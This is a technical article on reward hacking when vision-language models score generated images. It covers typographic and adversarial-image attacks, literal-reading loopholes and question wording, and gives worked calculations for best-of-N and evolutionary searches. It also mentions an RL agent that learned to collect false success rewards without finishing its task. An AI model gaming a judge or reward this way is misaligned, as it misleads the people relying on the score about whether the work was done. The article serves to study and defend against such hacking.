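# Reward hacking when a vision-language model judges generated images

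## How a search with a yes/no image judge works

A text-to-image generator produces images from a written request. Generators often miss part of the request, especially the number of objects. *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers* (Bucciarelli, Turri et al., 2026) tested the fast generator SANA-Sprint on GenEval, a benchmark of short prompts with an automatic checker. A single image had the right number of objects for only 56.0% of the counting prompts. The obvious remedy is to generate several images and keep the best one. People can choose it, but they are slow and cost money, so researchers now often use a vision-language model (VLM), which takes an image and text and answers in text.

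In that role the VLM is the judge. A search is any procedure that produces or selects pictures using the judge's answers, and a winner is any picture that the search returns or rewards. Some winners get a yes from the judge without meeting the request. This is reward hacking, which also occurs in many other settings where a program optimises a score.

### One request through the loop

Suppose someone wants a picture of six turtles. The generator draws eight candidates. Three show four turtles, two show seven, one shows six, and in the other two the shells overlap too much to count. A small program sends each picture to the judge with a question, such as "Does this figure show six turtles? Please answer yes or no", and turns the answer into a number.

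How the program uses the number depends on the kind of search, but no person counts the turtles at any point. The program may keep the top picture and discard the other seven. It may make small changes to the top picture, or to whatever produced it, and repeat the loop. Or it may adjust the generator itself so that pictures like the top one become more likely.

### How the judge arrives at a number

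Bucciarelli and colleagues divide the usual kind of judge into a visual encoder, a connector and a language model. The encoder turns the picture into a sequence of vectors, called image tokens. In their standard judge, it takes a picture of 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into 576 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. The connector, often a very small neural network, maps the image tokens into the space in which the language model represents words. The language model then processes the image tokens and the words of the question together. It has no other access to the picture, so if the encoder merges two overlapping turtles into one blob, the language model cannot separate them.

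In many VLMs, the image tokens come before the question and each token can depend only on the tokens before it, so the question can't affect how the model represents the image. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (*Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, 2024) considered this a handicap for a judge and trained CLIP-FlanT5, in which image and question tokens influence each other.

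The language model's output is a probability for every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one) to come next. It first computes a raw number for each token, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. A chatbot would pick a token, add it to the text and repeat. A judge can stop at the first token and read off the probability of "yes". Lin and colleagues made this the common form of the score under the name VQAScore, after visual question answering:

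VQAScore(image, text) = P("Yes" | image, question(text))

The question comes from a fixed template, "Does this figure show '{text}'? Please answer yes or no." *DEPICT* (2026) still uses this template for one part of its own score. VQAScore also tracks human opinion better than competing scores did at the time, though far from perfectly. In *Evaluating and Improving Compositional Text-to-Visual Generation*, Li, Lin and colleagues compared it with human ratings of generated images and found that it agreed with the raters on the order of two items (or on a tie) in 63.1% of pairs. PickScore, a model trained on human preferences, came next with 57.7%.

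Many implementations divide the yes-probability by the total for the two permitted answers. *OSCAR* (2026), a work on image retrieval, gives the derivation. Both probabilities have the same softmax denominator, which cancels, and only the two logits z remain:

p_yes / (p_yes + p_no) = 1 / (1 + exp(z_no − z_yes))

The choice between the plain and normalised scores can change which picture wins. For example, among the eight turtle pictures, the judge might give picture A a probability of 0.60 for "yes", 0.20 for "no" and 0.20 for all other tokens. It might give picture B 0.45 for "yes", 0.05 for "no" and 0.50 for other openings, such as "There" or "Six". The plain score is 0.60 for A and 0.45 for B, so A wins. The normalised score is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75 for A and 0.45/0.50 = 0.90 for B, so B wins. Spelling also affects the score, because "Yes", "yes" and "yes" with a space in front are different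 tokens. The image-generation agent in *Look Back to Move Forward* (2026), which checks each constraint of a prompt separately, adds up the probabilities of such variants before applying any threshold.

Both forms describe the judge's next word. The formula does not ensure that a normalised score of 0.90 means a 90% chance that the picture shows six turtles.

### A hard yes or a graded score

A program can also ignore the probabilities and take the judge's answer as a plain yes or no. *TIFA* (2023), an early metric of this family, also used answers without their probabilities. It generated multiple-choice questions from the prompt and scored a picture by the share that a VQA model answered correctly. If a program asks only one question and keeps only the yes or no, the search can't rank the pictures that got a yes.

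Bucciarelli and colleagues compared a search that picks at random among the pictures that got a "yes" with one that picks the picture with the highest token probability (made negative where the answer was "no"). With the standard judge, using the probability raised accuracy on GenEval from 75.3% to 78.8%. With their own judge, which works on the generator's internal states, it raised accuracy from 74.7% to 80.5%. The second gain deserves some caution because they trained that judge on labels from GenEval's own checker, which also graded the results. About 80% of the standard judge's scores lay within 0.05 of either end of the scale, so many candidates had nearly the same score.

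Setting the threshold for a yes above one half makes the judge stricter. *VLAW* (2026) uses a VLM to decide whether a robot in a video has completed its task. It reports that direct yes/no answers accept too many failures, and it accepts only videos with a yes-probability above 0.8. Such a threshold helps less when a search keeps the highest-scoring of many candidates, because that candidate is the one most likely to pass.

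Another way to get a graded score is to ask many small questions. Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Arena-T2I Hard*, have a language model split each prompt into yes/no questions and arrange them by dependency. For the turtles, "Are there turtles?" would come before "Are there exactly six?", and a no to the first would count as a no to the second, without asking the judge again. The score is the share of questions answered yes. They also compared the judges with a human annotator on 1,810 questions about 100 generated pictures, none of which a search had selected for the judge's approval. The two best judges gave the same answer as the annotator 93.0% and 91.9% of the time.

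### Five kinds of search

Best-of-N generates N images independently and keeps the one with the highest score. It needs only a generator that takes a prompt and returns an image, and a judge that scores each finished image. The judge can give a yes or no instead of a graded score, but then images can tie.

Local search over the starting noise looks for a better picture by changing the random noise a diffusion model starts from. The model removes this noise step by step, and with a deterministic sampler the same noise always leads to the same picture. The search tries several neighbours of one starting noise, keeps the one whose picture scores highest, and repeats from there. The judge again supplies only scores, but the searcher must be able to set the generator's noise.

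Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates, which can be images, prompts, or short drawing programs. In each round, it randomly changes or combines candidates and keeps the high-scoring ones for the next round. This method, too, needs only scores from the judge, and it doesn't need a neural generator if it works on pixels or drawing code.

Reinforcement learning changes the generator's weights so that the steps that led to high-scoring pictures become more probable. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) did this in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* by treating each denoising step as a decision and the finished picture's score as the reward. Their method requires access to the generator's weights but needs only scores from the judge.

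Gradient ascent through the judge computes how a small change to each pixel, or to the noise or weights that produced the image, would affect the probability of a yes, then takes a step in the direction that raises it. The searcher needs the judge's weights and has to differentiate through the judge, so the method doesn't work on a judge that only returns answers over the internet.

Methods that need little compute already help. When Li and colleagues ranked three to nine candidates by VQAScore, human ratings of the chosen pictures rose by 0.2 to 0.3 on a scale from 1 to 5. In Bucciarelli and colleagues' tests, best-of-6 with the standard judge raised SANA-Sprint's counting accuracy from 56.0% to 68.2%. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (Ma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) developed a local search over noise, called zero-order search, and also tested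 a search that uses gradients. Sending gradients back through the whole denoising process took far more time and memory, and had no significant advantage over zero-order search on the ImageNet image collection.

*Self-Rewarding Large Vision-Language Models for Optimizing Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) uses a VLM that scores from 0 to 5 how well the image matches the text, which gives the prompt search finer feedback than a yes or no.

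Reinforcement learning has a particular need for such steps. A widespread variant, GRPO, draws a group of pictures for each prompt and compares each reward r with the group's mean μ and standard deviation σ:

advantage = (r − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If a yes/no judge rejects all eight turtle pictures, every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from that prompt. With graded scores, a picture with five turtles may get 0.12 while the others get 0.03, so training pushes the generator toward pictures like it. Black and colleagues had the same problem with the prompt "a dolphin riding a bike", which their generator never managed before training. They concluded that it improved on this prompt only because training on easier prompts carried over. Their reward was the semantic similarity between the prompt and a VLM's description of the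 picture.

### Who runs these searches

In 2025 and 2026 such loops are mainly used to improve a generator before release, to choose among its pictures at the moment of use, and to compare generators with each other. A judge's mistakes can spread furthest in the first use, because they end up in the generator's weights. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a current example from Arena Intelligence and the University of California, Los Angeles. Arena Intelligence runs a public leaderboard where people vote between pairs of generated images. The team trained the generators FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram-4 on 10,000 prompts, with 182,000 yes/no questions about requested content and another 26,000 about unwanted additions. The VLM Qwen3.6-27B answered the questions during training, and a second reward model,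 trained on about five million human votes, scored general appeal.

On the leaderboard, FLUX.2-dev rose from 1,133 to 1,202 points. Ideogram-4 gained 20 points, with a margin of error of 13 on the trained model's score. The leaderboard scores come from people's votes, so the gains are not just a rise in the judge's own score. However, they don't show how much of the improvement came from the yes/no questions rather than the appeal model.

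When a judge picks an image at the moment of use, it usually has few candidates to choose from. Bucciarelli and colleagues note that commercial services often return no more than about four images per prompt, and they designed their judge for searches of that size. To compare generators, *Arena-T2I Hard* has a judge answer about 30 yes/no questions for each of 310 long prompts. Eleven commercial systems scored between 0.523 and 0.855 on it.

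### Reward hacking and its three forms

Reward hacking means raising the measured score without achieving, or while harming, what the score was meant to measure. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, say it happens because designers can compute only an imperfect proxy for what they want, and optimisation finds the cases where the two differ. Ma and colleagues call it verifier hacking when a search at generation time does this without training the generator. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) partly blames reward models that combine object correctness, layout and visual quality into a single number, since a gain in one can then hide a loss in another.

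Hong and colleagues trained the generator Janus-Pro against several rewards. One was a VLM judge similar to VQAScore, which computes its score from the probabilities of its answer tokens. That judge's score rose steadily during training while measures of human preference and aesthetic quality fell. Under every reward they tried, the images often had faults such as duplicated limbs or misshapen tennis rackets. Yet training on the VLM judge also raised the generator's score on WISE, a separate benchmark that rates consistency, realism and aesthetics, from 0.28 to 0.37. The same training run can produce both real improvement and reward hacking, so the hacking is easy to miss in an average score.

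With a yes/no judge, the hacking takes the form of a false yes: a yes for an image that a person who knows the intent of the request would reject. The turtle request can go wrong in three ways:

- The picture contains the written words "six turtles" beside three turtles or none, and the judge takes the writing for the animals; this is a typographic attack, and Black and colleagues met it in a generator they had trained.
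- The picture is an adversarial image, in which a texture or a faint pattern of pixels pushes the yes-probability up although a person plainly sees four turtles, or only noise.
- The picture uses a literal-reading loophole, for example by showing nine turtles, since a figure with nine turtles in it does, strictly speaking, show six.

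## Wording the question so that a literal yes is not enough

As the nine turtles example shows, a judge can answer a question correctly and still approve the wrong picture. Rewording the question usually leaves the same loophole if the new question is based only on the words of the request.

### Five pictures of a cat on a skateboard

In this example, someone requests "a cat on a skateboard" and wants to see a real cat riding one. The five pictures described here are constructed examples, not the output of any search. The first shows a bedroom with a large poster of a cat riding a skateboard, and the second shows a toy cat on a skateboard. The third is a collage of four panels, one of which shows the wanted scene. The fourth is a wide view of a city with a tiny cat on a tiny skateboard in one corner. In the fifth, a cat sits on the pavement beside a skateboard. The table gives a strictly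 literal reader's answers.

| Question | Poster | Toy | Collage | Tiny figure | Cat beside board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the picture show a cat on a skateboard? | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Is there a cat? | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Is there a skateboard? | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Is the cat on the skateboard? | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Is the cat a live animal and not a toy? | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
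| Are the cat and board in the scene itself, not on a poster or screen inside it? | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Is the picture one undivided scene? | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Do the cat and board fill at least a tenth of the picture? | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

The top four questions use only the words of the request, and they reject only the cat beside the board. The bottom four depend on what the person wants. Someone designing a toy advertisement, for example, would drop the question about a live animal and keep the others. Each of the bottom four closes only one loophole, so the poster still passes the question about a live animal because the photograph on it shows one.

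### Documented cases

*Test-time Scaling of Diffusions with Flow Maps* (Sabour, Albergo and colleagues, 2025) describes the clearest published case. The researchers used gradients from a judge to steer a generator as it produced a picture. Their prompt was "An analog clock showing exactly 4:45", and the judge's question was "Is the analog clock showing 4:45?" The resulting image had "4:45" written on the clock face but the hands at another time, and it got a high score. They also warn that a search can find images that satisfy the literal question without achieving the intended effect.

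*Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes a milder case that involves no search. People and a VLM answered the same questions about generated pictures. One prompt was for a sign reading "no dogs" with a happy dog on it. The VLM said yes when asked whether the sign said "no dogs", but people said no because, Cho and colleagues explain, they took the question to mean that the sign should say only that. Li and colleagues found the opposite kind of misreading, in which the judge took "two shoes" to mean two pairs.

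This limited evidence shows that such readings occur and that a search can end on one, but not how often. The poster, toy and collage examples remain thought experiments.

### The quotation marks in the VQAScore template

With the request filled in, the VQAScore template reads: "Does this figure show 'a cat on a skateboard'?" Quotation marks often mean that the words themselves are the subject. Under that reading, the answer is yes for an image that contains only the words "a cat on a skateboard". The word "figure" makes this reading a little easier, since figures in books and papers often contain labels.

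Judges may or may not read the template this way. Li and colleagues got good rankings with it, but they ranked small sets of ordinary generated pictures, which no search had pushed towards containing text. Removing the quotation marks is easy, and so is replacing "show" with a description of the scene, such as "Is a live cat standing or sitting on a skateboard in this scene?" These changes alone won't stop a search from using text, though. The clock question had no quotation marks, and the search still produced a dial with the time written on it.

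Sabour and colleagues first tried a long, unambiguous question that ruled out the known cheats. This worked when there were only a few edge cases. With four or more conditions, they could no longer tell what the score depended on, and the search got stuck in local optima. The bottom half of the cat table already has four such conditions.

### One question or a list

Their second attempt split the question into simpler ones and added up the answers. For the clock, they asked separately whether the hour hand pointed between 4 and 5, the minute hand at 9, and the second hand at 12. This needed more calls to the judge but was more robust.

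*TIFA* had already automated writing such lists, with 25,000 questions for 4,000 prompts. Davidsonian Scene Graph is a stricter version. A language model first breaks the prompt into the smallest statements that can be true or false of a picture, then turns each into a yes/no question. Finally, it marks which questions make sense only if the answer to another is yes. For "an ostrich standing on a couch", the questions are whether there is an ostrich, whether there is a couch, whether the ostrich is standing, and whether it is on the couch.

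Each question should cover one fact, and no two should cover the same fact. Experts checked the questions for 30 prompts and found that 96.5% of the Davidsonian questions covered a single fact, compared with 78.5% of TIFA's, and that 97.5% were unique, compared with 65.4%. Duplicates give one fact extra weight in the score, so if three questions are about the cat, a picture can score well on the cat alone.

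The dependencies work as in *Arena-T2I Hard* and address contradictory answers. For the prompt "A car playing soccer", a VLM answered that there was no car in the picture and then that the car was playing soccer. With PaLI, the best of the three VLMs tested, the dependency rule raised agreement with human answers to individual questions from 65.2% to 73.8%. It made almost no difference to how well the total score tracked people's overall ratings of a picture.

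Li and colleagues' results seem to favour a single question. With the same VLM, VQAScore, which asks one question about the whole request, agreed with human raters on 63.1% of pairs, while the Davidsonian score, which uses a list of questions, agreed on 54.2%. When each method chose the best of nine pictures, VQAScore raised DALL-E 3's average human rating by 0.22 points on a five-point scale and the Davidsonian score raised it by 0.07. For SD-XL, the gains were 0.27 and 0.10. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, since VQAScore uses a graded probability and the Davidsonian score counts right answers.

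These results don't contradict Sabour and colleagues' experience with the clock, because following the judge's gradients is much more likely to exploit its mistakes than choosing among nine pictures is. A single question is probably better for ranking a handful of candidates, and a list of questions is probably safer under a strong search. The evidence that a list is safer is a remark without numbers.

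A more important limit here is that splitting the prompt produces questions only about what the prompt explicitly describes. Cho and colleagues tell the language model to add nothing else. This is right for a benchmark, but even a perfect Davidsonian list for "a cat on a skateboard" still passes the poster, the toy, the collage and the tiny figure. The clock questions helped because they named the hands, which the prompt never mentions. But they can still pass a wrong clock, because an hour hand just past 4 lies between 4 and 5, while at 4:45 it should be three quarters of the way.

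### Scoring a cat beside a skateboard

For the request "a cat on a skateboard", the Davidsonian list has three questions: is there a cat, is there a skateboard, and is the cat on the skateboard? The picture of a cat beside a skateboard gets yes, yes and no. Its score is the average, 2/3, although it lacks the main thing requested.

A picture with a skateboard and no cat scores 1/3 under the dependency rule, because the answers are no, yes and an automatic no. Cho and colleagues also tried dropping the dependent question, which would give 1/2. If the judge answers all three questions separately and wrongly says yes to the last, the picture scores 2/3, the same as one with a cat beside the board.

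The average is a poor guide for a search because nearly every candidate earns points on the easy questions. *TIFA* found that generators of its time were good at common objects and animals but struggled with several objects together and with spatial relations. For this request, candidates differ most on the relation, which accounts for only a third of the score.

Graded answers can make this worse. In a constructed example, picture A shows the cat beside the board, with both in plain view. Picture B shows the cat on the board, but the cat hides most of it.

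| | Cat? | Skateboard? | Cat on skateboard? | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture A | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Picture B | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.27 |

Averaging the scores ranks A first, while multiplying them ranks B first. With multiplication, a very clear cat can't make up for a missing relation. But one mistaken no can give a good picture a low score, and long lists produce low scores even without a mistake: eight answers of 0.90 multiply to 0.43. A searcher who uses the product should therefore keep the list short, or instead reject any picture that fails a required question and rank the rest by the whole-request score.

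### Counts, negations and impossible requests

A question about a count needs the word "exactly" and a rule about what to count. "Are there exactly six live turtles in the scene, not counting reflections or pictures of turtles?" is less ambiguous than "six turtles". The question can also be "How many turtles are there?", with the program comparing the number with six, so that the wording doesn't suggest the answer. Neither wording helps a judge that can't count. Cho and colleagues found PaLI wrong on about 40% of counting questions, and Li and colleagues report that their judge also struggled with large numbers of objects. Both judges are old, but the test is easy to repeat on a new one.

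An empty picture can satisfy a negation. A plain grey square contains no cars, so for the request "a street with no cars", the list of questions must first establish that there is a street. A judge that says yes too easily will reject good pictures when asked "Are there any cars?" and accept bad ones when asked "Is the street free of cars?" In a search, the second error is worse, because the search collects the bad pictures that pass. Asking both questions and requiring a no to the first and a yes to the second guards against either error.

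Sabour and colleagues' "bicycle with square wheels" is strange, but a generator can draw it, whereas no picture can show a triangle with four sides. A best-of-N search will still return an image for the triangle, because some candidate always has the highest score, so the program needs a threshold below which it returns nothing. Contradictory requests are also useful for testing a judge, because every yes is wrong and nobody has to label the pictures.

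### How readily the judge says yes

The judge's general tendency to say yes is one property worth measuring before any search, because good wording cannot make up for it.

Cho and colleagues compared PaLI's answers with people's on pictures from three generators. PaLI approved between 80.5% and 83.9% of the content, and people approved between 59.1% and 66.2%. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, people rejected 40.9% of the content, and PaLI's approval rate was 21.4 percentage points higher than theirs. PaLI must therefore have approved at least half of what people rejected, even if it also approved everything they approved.

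PaLI's surplus of passes over people varied between sets of prompts. On prompts from real users, PaLI passed 89.7% for Stable Diffusion, while people passed 46.9%. Many of these prompts led to questions such as whether a city was "highly detailed", and people disagreed with one another about these too. A question used in a search should therefore avoid such adjectives or replace them with something visible.

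In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a VLM judge with a generic prompt gave a binary reward to an agent in a nut-assembly task. The judge often reported success before the task was complete, and the agent learned to collect those rewards without ever completing it. The paper's remedy is to optimise the judge's prompt. The agent did not generate images, but a judge that wrongly says yes to a picture rewards an image generator's failure in the same way.

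A user can measure this tendency for a particular request by labeling a few dozen pictures by hand and counting how many of the rejected ones the judge accepts. The set should include near misses, such as the cat beside the skateboard, because almost any judge will reject a picture of a teapot. A quicker check is to ask opposite questions about the same picture. A judge that answers yes to both "Is the cat on the skateboard?" and "Is the cat on the ground beside the skateboard?" is not much use for this request.

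### What the judge answers without a picture

The other property is how well the answer can be predicted from the text alone. Cats and skateboards appear together in many jokes and videos, so a language model may rate the request as plausible without seeing an image. Asking the same question with the image removed tests for this.

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Alignment in LVLMs with Debiased Self-Judgment*, did this with VLMs that judged their own captions. LLaVA-1.5 described 500 photographs and then answered "Is the description accurate?" for each. The score was the logit for "Yes". They then asked again without the photographs and called the result the blind self-judgment score. They repeated the comparison with two other VLMs. They measured Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two scores put the items in the same order and 0 when they have no monotonic relation.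 The results were as follows:

| Model | Score with image and blind score | Score with image and measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 0.371 | 0.629 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 0.296 | 0.750 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.273 | 0.673 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the text biases the judgments. Their results also fit a milder reading. Plausible captions are more often true, so even a judge that relied wholly on the photograph would correlate somewhat with one that couldn't see it. The models also judged their own captions of real photographs, not generated pictures made to fit a request, so the figures don't apply directly to an image search.

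Their correction subtracts the blind score from the ordinary one:

corrected score = (1 + α) × score with image − α × blind score

They set α to 1 when choosing sentences for captions. In a search for one fixed request, this correction cannot change the winner, because the question, and therefore the blind score, is the same for every candidate. It also cancels out in GRPO, which subtracts the mean of each prompt's group. The blind score can help set a threshold and compare results across requests. For example, a yes-probability of 0.85 with the picture is weak evidence if the judge gives 0.80 without it, but much stronger evidence if the judge gives 0.05.

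A blank image is worth testing as well as no image. With no image, a modern VLM may begin its answer with a remark that there is no image, which leaves very little probability for either "yes" or "no" and makes the normalised score unreliable. With a blank grey image, the correct answer is "no" because the image contains no cat, so any substantial probability of "yes" is an error.

### Scoring against contrasting descriptions

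A wrong description makes a better comparison than a missing picture, because its score does vary from candidate to candidate. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, built a method called TextNorm on this idea. It scores the picture y against the request x₀ and against several descriptions x₁ to xₘ that are similar in wording but different in meaning, then takes a softmax:

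TextNorm(x₀, y) = exp(r(x₀, y)/τ) / [exp(r(x₀, y)/τ) + Σⱼ exp(r(xⱼ, y)/τ)]

Here r is the original score, the sum runs over the contrasting descriptions, and the temperature τ sets how strongly small differences count. For "two dogs", the contrasts might be "three dogs" and "three cats". Simple rules can produce contrasts for counts, and a language model given examples of common generator mistakes can write them for more complicated requests.

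In a constructed example, the prompt is "a cat on a skateboard". A picture of a cat beside a skateboard scores 0.80 for that prompt, 0.90 for "a cat beside a skateboard" and 0.20 for "a dog on a skateboard". A picture of a cat riding the skateboard scores 0.78, 0.40 and 0.25 for the same three captions. The original score for the prompt is therefore higher for the wrong picture. With τ = 0.1, TextNorm gives the wrong picture 0.27 and the correct one 0.97.

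Kim and colleagues tested the method on 27,500 pictures that human annotators had labelled good or bad. They measured the chance that a score ranks a good picture above a bad one. The preference model PickScore reached 0.764 on its own. Contrasts from a language model raised this to 0.780, random contrasts lowered it to 0.641, and adding a second reward model brought it to 0.822. More of the gain came from combining two models than from the contrasts. When people compared text-image alignment after fine-tuning, the full method won twice as often as the original reward models.

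TextNorm predates the current use of large VLM judges as rewards, and its tests used other kinds of scoring models. The formula can also take a yes-probability, but each contrast then requires another call to the judge. For a literal-reading loophole, the contrasts should name the unwanted readings, such as "a poster of a cat on a skateboard" and "a toy cat on a skateboard", because the method won't catch a reading that isn't listed.

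Later methods have used other comparisons, such as Yang and colleagues' blind score. In 2026, Ban and colleagues compared pictures that a generator made from the same prompt before and after training, to detect an unrequested drift towards photorealism.

### Whether literal satisfaction is a cheat

People disagree about whether to call a winner like the poster cheating. On one view it isn't, because the question was whether the picture showed a cat on a skateboard, and it does. A best-of-N program compares scores and has no access to what the person meant, so the fault lies in the question, and the person who wrote it has to fix it.

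The other view judges the poster by the purpose of the search. Hong and colleagues define reward hacking by the true objective rather than the reward as written, so the poster meets their definition however the question was worded. Sabour and colleagues also call the writing on the clock a way to "cheat", though they put the word in quotation marks. A human illustrator who delivered the poster could not easily defend it by pointing to the wording of the order, because everyone involved knew what the customer wanted.

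The comparison with the illustrator fits the judge better than the search program. A VLM has learned from a great deal of ordinary language use and can often work out what a request is for, so it is reasonable to expect more than a literal reading from it. How much more depends on whether it can infer the intent from the prompt. For example, it can tell from "an analog clock showing exactly 4:45" that the hands should show that time, but it can't tell from "a cat on a skateboard" whether a toy is acceptable.

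Giving the judge's exact question to a person who doesn't know the purpose of the search often locates the fault. If that person also says yes to the poster, the wording is at fault and a new question may fix it. Most people would say no to the clock because its hands are in the wrong place, and in that case the judge needs correcting as well as the wording. Both pictures still count as false yeses, because the person who made the request would reject them.

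## Choosing how hard to search

Even a judge with a well-worded question makes some mistakes. The number of misjudged images that get selected depends on the search as well as the judge, and simple arithmetic can give a rough estimate before the search is run. The rates in the three calculations below are assumed for illustration, not measured from a real generator.

### Accepting any picture that gets a yes

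Suppose a generator draws 1,000 independent candidates for the six turtles. Of these, 2% show six turtles, 0.5% are text cheats with the words "six turtles" written in them, and the rest are ordinary failures, such as five turtles. The judge's yes-rates differ for the three groups:

| Kind of picture | Number | Yes-rate | Expected yeses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six turtles | 20 | 90% | 18 |
| Text cheat | 5 | 80% | 4 |
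| Ordinary failure | 975 | 1% | 9.75 |

The judge is right about more than 98% of these pictures. Even so, about 43% of its yeses (13.75 of 31.75) are false, because far more pictures fail than succeed.

The number of candidates doesn't change this share, since 10,000 candidates would give ten times as many yeses of each kind as 1,000. A larger N only raises the chance of finding at least one yes, from about 28% with ten candidates to 96% with 100.

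The difficulty of the request matters much more. If only 0.01% of the pictures match the request, 1,000 candidates yield on average 0.09 true yeses and almost 14 false ones, so about 99% of yeses are false, even though the judge is as good as before. People are likely to search longest on the requests that are hardest for the generator, where a yes is least likely to be correct.

In the original example, ordinary failures produce more false yeses than text cheats do. Removing every text cheat would lower the share of yeses that are false from 43% to 35%. Cutting the judge's yes-rate for ordinary failures from 1% to 0.1% instead would lower it to 22%. A program that accepts any yes therefore benefits more from a judge that counts turtles accurately than from a defence against text cheats.

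### Keeping the highest score

When the program ranks the candidates, a larger search is more likely to select a cheat. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is a cheat that scores higher than any true picture. The program will select a cheat if at least one appears among the N candidates, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.999^N. That is about 1% for 10 candidates, 10% for 100 and 63% for 1,000.

Adding two more assumptions gives the whole outcome: 2% of the candidates are true, and every true picture outscores every ordinary failure.

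| N | A cheat wins | A true picture wins | An ordinary failure wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 18.1% | 80.9% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 78.5% | 12.0% |
| 150 | 13.9% | 81.9% | 4.1% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 36.8% | 0.0% |

The chance of a true winner peaks at about 150 candidates and then falls. This decline doesn't show up in the winning score, because adding candidates can never lower the highest score.

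Whether a real cheat outscores every true picture depends on the judge. Bucciarelli and colleagues' standard judge, for example, gave mostly scores near the ends of the scale. If a cheat ties with the true pictures and the program picks among them at random, the result is closer to the calculation for accepting any picture that gets a yes. A finer score usually separates good pictures from bad ones better, but it also lets a cheat scoring 0.999 beat a true picture scoring 0.990.

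### Breeding from the winners

Evolutionary search applies the judge's preference again in every generation. Suppose cheats pass the judge eight times as often as other candidates, and their offspring inherit the cheat. If the population starts with one cheat for every 1,000 other candidates, the ratio grows eightfold each generation, to 8, 64, 512 and then 4,096 cheats per 1,000 others. After four generations, cheats outnumber the other candidates by about four to one.

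Perfect inheritance is a strong assumption. If half of the cheats' offspring lose the cheat, the odds after four generations are only about 1 to 5, which is still about 200 times the starting odds.

True pictures can spread in the same way. Suppose the first population has 20 true pictures and 5 text cheats, and offspring are always the same kind as their parents. At the yes-rates in the first table, the ratio of true pictures to cheats rises from 4 to 1 to about 6.4 to 1 in four generations. Evolution is therefore most dangerous when the first population contains no true pictures, or when true pictures are harder to inherit than cheats. True pictures of the turtles may well be harder to inherit, because one mutation that adds or removes a turtle spoils the count, while a written caption can survive many small changes to the rest of the picture.

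Reinforcement learning also selects repeatedly, which is one reason trainers often add a penalty that keeps the generator near its starting point.

### How far best-of-N can move from the generator

Best-of-N has a built-in limit. The usual way to express it is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. Here it compares the winners with the generator's ordinary output:

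KL ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N

To derive the divergence, let u be the share of the generator's pictures that a given picture outscores. For one random picture, u is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N random pictures, the probability density of u is N·u^(N−1). The divergence is the average logarithm of this density for the best picture, log N + (N − 1) × (average of log u), where the average of log u is −1/N.

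The formula is exact when no two pictures can tie. Ties make the divergence smaller, so in general the formula is only an upper bound, as Beirami and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Many earlier papers had treated it as an equality. With natural logarithms, the bound is 1.4 for N = 10, 3.6 for N = 100 and 5.9 for N = 1,000.

A related limit that is easier to use is that best-of-N can make any kind of picture at most N times as likely. If the generator produces a pixel pattern once in a million pictures, a search through 1,000 candidates returns it at most 0.1% of the time. This protects well against exploits that the generator almost never produces by itself.

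Neither limit measures quality. The formula contains only N, so it gives the same bound for a perfect judge and for one that scores blurry pictures higher. The search through 1,000 candidates that returns a cheat 63% of the time still stays within the bound of 5.9. The limits also don't apply to evolution, local search or gradient ascent, because the later candidates in those searches aren't independent draws from the generator.

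### Goodhart's law and over-optimisation

The general problem predates image generators. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

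Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they let a large reward model stand in for the human raters and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then optimised answers against the small models, using best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and checked the results with the large one. The large model's score first rose and then fell. For best-of-N, they fitted the gain with this curve:

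gain = d × (α − β × d), where d = √KL

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If quality peaked at N = 10, for example, it would return to the level of a single sample at about N = 740. The curve comes from work on text, and image judges may not follow it, but its shape matches the table of turtle winners above.

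Later theory is consistent with this. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved that best-of-N can perform optimally with a well-chosen N if the model already produces good answers often enough, but that it suffers from reward hacking when N is too large.

### Loss of variety in searches over noise

Ma and colleagues studied the problem in image generators and first used the term "verifier hacking" for a loss of variety. They searched for better starting noise for SiT-XL, a diffusion model that generates pictures from ImageNet class labels such as "loggerhead turtle". The verifiers in these experiments were image classifiers built on the vision models CLIP and DINO, not VLMs answering yes or no. Each picture's score was the classifier's logit for the requested class.

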